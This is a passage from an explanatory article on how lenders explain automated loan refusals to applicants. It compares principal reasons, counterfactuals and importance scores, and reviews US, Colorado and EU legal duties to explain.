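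In their reanalysis of Bansal and colleagues' review tasks, the explanations contained almost no useful information that people's own decisions didn't already reflect, which may explain the disappointing results. Fake hotel reviews were different because people were poor at detecting them without help, and LIME's highlights raised accuracy by 10 percentage points. But highlighting random words raised it by 7 points, and the margins of error overlap, so much of the benefit may not have come from which words LIME chose.

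The limit rises if the AI has information people lack. If the lender's model also received bank transactions that the officer couldn't see, its advice could improve even an ideal officer's decisions. An experiment in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) supports this. Working with the AI improved people's decisions more, compared with working alone, when the AI had more information they weren't already using.

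People may also know things that aren't in the model's features, such as that the arrears were the bank's mistake. Guo and colleagues suggest detecting this by checking whether people's unaided decisions help to predict the outcome once the model's features are known. If they do, the calculation has to include those decisions, or the limit will be too low.

Nobody knows exactly how every combination of features relates to repayment, as the ideal decision-maker does, so the limit may be far above what any explanation could achieve. It is most informative when it is low, because it then rules out a large benefit without an experiment. Guo and colleagues recommend first observing how people decide without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what those decisions miss. In the invented example, the lender would learn that its officer ignores arrears. A note about arrears on the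 files of applicants with stable jobs might then help more than a full set of importance scores on every file.

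## What a person refused by a model should be told

A loan officer needs an explanation to decide whether to follow the model's advice. An applicant receives one after the lender has refused the loan, and may want to use it differently. They may want to understand the refusal, which means knowing what the lender considered and what counted against them. They may want to contest it, for instance by showing that a missed payment was the bank's mistake or that the lender had no right to consider a certain fact. Or they may want recourse, a change they can make to get a better decision next time.

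A refused applicant needs different information depending on whether the arrears are real. If the arrears are the bank's mistake, the applicant needs to know that they counted against the application, and what the lender has on file about them, in order to contest the error. If the arrears are real, it is more useful to know that low debt alone would have been enough for approval.

### Three notices for one refusal

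The refused applicant has a stable job, high debt and recent arrears, and scored 50 when approval requires 60. The lender could send any of these notices, all of them true:

- **Principal reasons:** "We refused your application because of your recent missed payments and your level of debt."
- **Counterfactual:** "We would have approved your application if your debt had been low and nothing else had been different."
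- **Scores:** "Compared with the average applicant, you gained 18.75 points for your job and lost 5 for your debt and 11.25 for your missed payments."

| Notice | Understanding | Contesting | Changing the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal reasons | names what counted against the applicant, but not how much | shows which two records to check | gives no target |
| Counterfactual | names one thing the refusal depended on | useless if the mistake is in the payment record | gives a definite target |
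| Scores | shows what counted for and against the applicant | shows which records to check | gives no target, and the sizes can mislead |

The counterfactual is the best guide to action, but it could lead an applicant with a false payment record to reduce their debt when a phone call to the bank would have raised their score to 80. The importance scores are the most comprehensive but the easiest to misread, partly because their total is positive even though the applicant was refused.

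Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, trace the difference between the first two notices to two ideas of what a lender owes the applicant. Principal reasons justify a decision, on the view that a person deserves to know what weighed most heavily in it even if they can't change it. Counterfactuals offer guidance on what the applicant could change. A lender that mentions only the easiest change may conceal that the decision rested largely on something nobody can change. Suppose a lender illegally deducted 30 points for an applicant's race. It could truthfully write that low debt would have been enough for approval, and the applicant would never learn of the deduction.

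### When following the advice doesn't work

Principal reasons and counterfactuals both mention only a few of the model's features. Barocas and colleagues argue that such explanations are useful only under four assumptions, which lenders seldom examine.

One is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. Suppose a model counts income and length of employment, and the notice recommends a higher income. An applicant who moves to a better-paid job resets their length of employment to zero, and the lender may refuse them again. An applicant who stays and waits for a pay rise improves on both features, so a smaller rise than the notice states may be enough. In the invented loan model, the applicant can't simply bring about even "no recent arrears". Paying what they owe doesn't undo the missed payments, which count until the lender no longer considers them recent.

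Lenders also assume that the data show how to compare unlike features. To find the smallest change, a program has to put dollars and years on a common scale, which it usually bases on how widely each feature varies in the training data. Barocas and colleagues imagine one lender in whose data a year in the job is equivalent to $5,000 of income, and another in whose data it is equivalent to $10,000. An applicant would qualify with either $7,000 more income or one more year in the job. On the $5,000 scale, the extra income is equivalent to 1.4 years, so the notice recommends staying another year. On the $10,000 scale, it is equivalent to 0.7 years, so the notice recommends earning more. Neither scale reflects how hard each change would be for this applicant, which can differ greatly from one person to another.

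Another assumption is that the loan can be considered apart from the rest of the applicant's life. Someone about to change jobs for better health insurance gains little from advice to stay in their current job. Omissions from the notice can also do harm. An applicant who reads that they should raise their income and reduce their debt, but not that length of employment counts, may change jobs and lose the benefit of doing both.

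The remaining assumption is that the model is stable, responds in a consistent direction and produces a simple yes or no. Lenders routinely retrain their models, so someone who spends a year reducing their debt may then face different rules. Wachter and colleagues, whose work Barocas and colleagues discuss, therefore proposed that the law make lenders honour a counterfactual as a promise. A model may also favour people who have spent two to four years in a job over those who have spent five or more, so an applicant who waits too long may miss the favoured range. Lenders set interest rates as well as approving loans, so a borrower who wants only a cheap loan may do everything the notice recommends and then qualify for an expensive one.

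Barocas and colleagues argue from examples like these and don't estimate how often real notices fail. A lender could prevent some of the failures by restricting the model so that an increase in a favourable feature never lowers an applicant's chances, stating the interest rate, and honouring its advice for a fixed period. It can't prevent failures that depend on the applicant's costs and other plans, because it doesn't know what those are.

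### The lender's choice

Since a notice can't mention everything, the lender has to decide on the applicant's behalf what to include. To choose well, it would need to know about the applicant's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox: the lender would have to intrude on people's privacy to give them more control over their lives. They concede that people sometimes gain from such an exchange. Clients tell their lawyers private things and let them make important decisions, and nobody considers this a loss of autonomy. But lenders don't have a lawyer's duty to act in the client's interest.

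Choosing which change to describe to the applicant also gives the lender a new kind of power. If any of several changes would lead to a loan, each at a different interest rate, the lender can describe the one that earns it the most money.

One remedy is to let applicants try out changes. In the invented model, though, eight trials would reveal the result for every kind of applicant, and a company that wants to keep its model secret is unlikely to allow that. A less drastic remedy, when few changes would reverse the decision, is to list them all. The refused applicant could reverse the decision with either of two minimal changes, low debt or a clean record, and the lender can mention both. With hundreds of features, there may be far too many such changes to list, in which case the lender still has to choose which to mention.

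### Principal reasons in US law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a creditor to give a refused applicant a statement of the specific principal reasons or explain how to obtain one. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from the trade association America's Credit Unions, notes that under the regulation it is not enough to state that an applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet the creditor's internal standards. A notice saying only that the applicant scored 50 and needed 60 would therefore be insufficient.

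*Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer finance, requires the reasons to accurately describe factors that the creditor actually considered or scored. The creditor may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to help. The creditor doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is acceptable even though the applicant can't tell from it whether they had lived there for too short a time. The law therefore helps applicants understand and contest a refusal more than it helps them with recourse.

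Importance scores fit this duty well because the commentary describes a very similar method. It assumes a scoring system that awards points for each factor, and it gives the creditor two ways to select reasons. The creditor may choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who scored at or just above the passing mark. The creditor may also use any other method that produces substantially similar results. If a model only adds up points, an applicant's points for a factor minus the average points equal that factor's Shapley value under marginal averaging, and the two methods differ only in which applicants are used to calculate the average.

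The invented loan model doesn't award separate points for each factor, because the job and the payment record interact. Shapley values can still assign points to each factor, but the two references then produce different notices for the same refusal. The only applicants who barely pass, with a score of exactly 60, have a stable job, low debt and recent arrears.

| Reference | Job | Debt | Arrears | Reasons in the notice |
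|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | +18.75 | −5 | −11.25 | missed payments, debt |
| Applicants who barely passed | 0 | −10 | 0 | debt |

With the lower reference, the arrears drop off the list of negative scores because the people who barely passed had them too. Yet the applicant would have been approved with a clean record, so it is hard to deny that the arrears were a principal reason for the refusal. Barocas and colleagues point out that neither the Act nor the regulation properly defines "principal reason". A lender that wants to be safe should include every factor that has a negative score or appears among the changes that would have reversed the decision.

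Two other choices could make the reasons wrong. If a program ranks features by the size of their scores and ignores the sign, the refused applicant's stable job becomes the main reason for the refusal, even though it counted in the applicant's favor. Conditional averaging can also give a score to a feature the model never used. A lender could not lawfully list that feature, because the commentary requires reasons to relate only to factors actually scored.

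Accurate importance scores do not help an applicant if the notice describes the features vaguely. Circular 2023-03, published in the Federal Register (CFPB, 2024), gives the example of an algorithm that refuses an applicant because of their profession. A notice that cites "insufficient projected income" would probably break the law, even if the lender believes that the profession matters because of future earnings. A lender that cuts someone's credit limit because of where they shop would probably have to give details such as the type of shop or goods, not just "purchasing history". The earlier Circular 2022-03 affirmed that creditors must give reasons even when they use a complex algorithm.

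The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 documents covered by *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), and the National Consumer Law Center's summary of that notice says it contains no objection to their content. The agency described the step as "not necessarily final", according to America's Credit Unions in *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, but decided not to enforce or rely on the documents. The duty remains, since it comes from the Act and the regulation. Even before the withdrawal, circulars were policy statements that imposed no legal requirements on outside parties, according to the agency's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars*. The circulars' reading of the regulation may still be right, but lenders can no longer assume that the agency will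 apply it.

The CFPB has amended Regulation B from 21 July 2026, which affects what applicants can do with the reasons they receive. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, by the law firm Cooley, lists three groups of changes. None is about refusal notices, but one removes "disparate impact" claims, in which an applicant argues that a neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group. An applicant who learns that their neighbourhood counted against them now has a weaker case under this regulation, unless the lender intentionally used neighbourhood as a proxy for something like race. State laws and the Fair Housing Act may still allow disparate impact claims.

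A new Colorado law will give applicants more help with contesting automated decisions from 1 January 2027. It replaces an earlier act that the state never implemented (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Banks will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data it used to refuse a loan, and give them a way to correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). The state has also adopted rules on when a company may decline a request for human review (PYMNTS, 2026, *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*). Importance scores can't satisfy the duty to show the data. An applicant could learn from a score of −11.25 that missed payments counted, but would have to see the entry for March to recognise it as the bank's mistake. A list of the top few features could also leave out the incorrect one.

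### The European right to an explanation

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

A mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", but the information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court found that she could not understand from this how the company had made its prediction.

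The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The main purpose of this right is to let people state their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. She therefore has to be able to understand which of her data the company used and, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them. A company can't avoid this duty because the calculation is complex. It also can't meet the duty by handing over an algorithm or describing every step in detail, since neither would be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that the Austrian court might accept an account of how far different data would have led to a different result.

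An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted the company to disclose much more, including the formula, the value it assigned to the applicant for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year. She could have used these to check whether the explanation was true. The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's proposal. If a company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law may not impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets. An applicant may therefore have to rely on someone else to verify the explanation.

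The judgment doesn't settle whether importance scores are enough. The Vienna court had asked whether people must be told how much each variable influenced their rating, which is close to asking for a feature attribution. The Court answered with a general standard instead of ruling on each item. "Equal weighting" was a crude statement of importance, and it was found inadequate. Scores for a particular applicant are more informative, because they show which data counted for and against that person. But they still omit much of the procedure, including the approval threshold and how features combine, and they don't show what would have happened with different data. A lender that sent only these scores would take a considerable legal risk.

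The counterfactual notice follows the Court's suggestion more closely, but an applicant who reads only that low debt would have led to approval doesn't learn that the lender also used their employment and payment history. A notice based on a simplified version of the lender's formula would also fall short, because it would describe principles the lender had not "actually" applied.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a further right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on a high-risk AI system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where EU law doesn't already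 provide it, so it matters most when a person makes the final decision with a model's help, which the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions may not cover.

A refused applicant may already have this right or may have to wait for it until December 2027. The online text of Article 86 gives 2 August 2026 as its start date. In June 2026, however, the EU postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, as the leasing industry's federation Leaseurope reports in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). These systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness. Leaseurope describes the postponement as covering the provisions for high-risk systems and doesn't mention Article 86. That article is in the Act's provisions on remedies, not in the chapter that sets requirements for high-risk systems, so postponing the requirements need not postpone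 the right.

Importance scores could meet at most part of the duty to explain a refusal. They may help identify the main elements of the decision, but they describe only the model. An applicant would also need to know whether the loan officer followed the model's score automatically or treated it as one factor among several, and whether the officer could have overruled it.

### Writing a better notice

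For the refused applicant, a short notice can meet all three needs:

"Our automated system gave your application 50 points, and approval requires 60. Your stable job counted in your favour, but your high debt and recent missed payments counted against you. Either low debt or no recent missed payments would have been enough for approval, with everything else the same. We have enclosed the information we used. If you send us evidence that any of it is wrong, a member of staff will review the decision."

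The applicant can see from this notice what mattered, which records to check and what would have changed the result. The lender may use a different model next year, so it should also say how long its advice will remain valid. The notice reveals a good deal about a model this small. A notice for a model with hundreds of features would reveal much less, but the lender would again have to decide which reasons and changes to include.

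Importance scores can help the lender with that decision. A program can take the features with the most negative scores, change their values one at a time and in combination, and record whether the model's decision changes.
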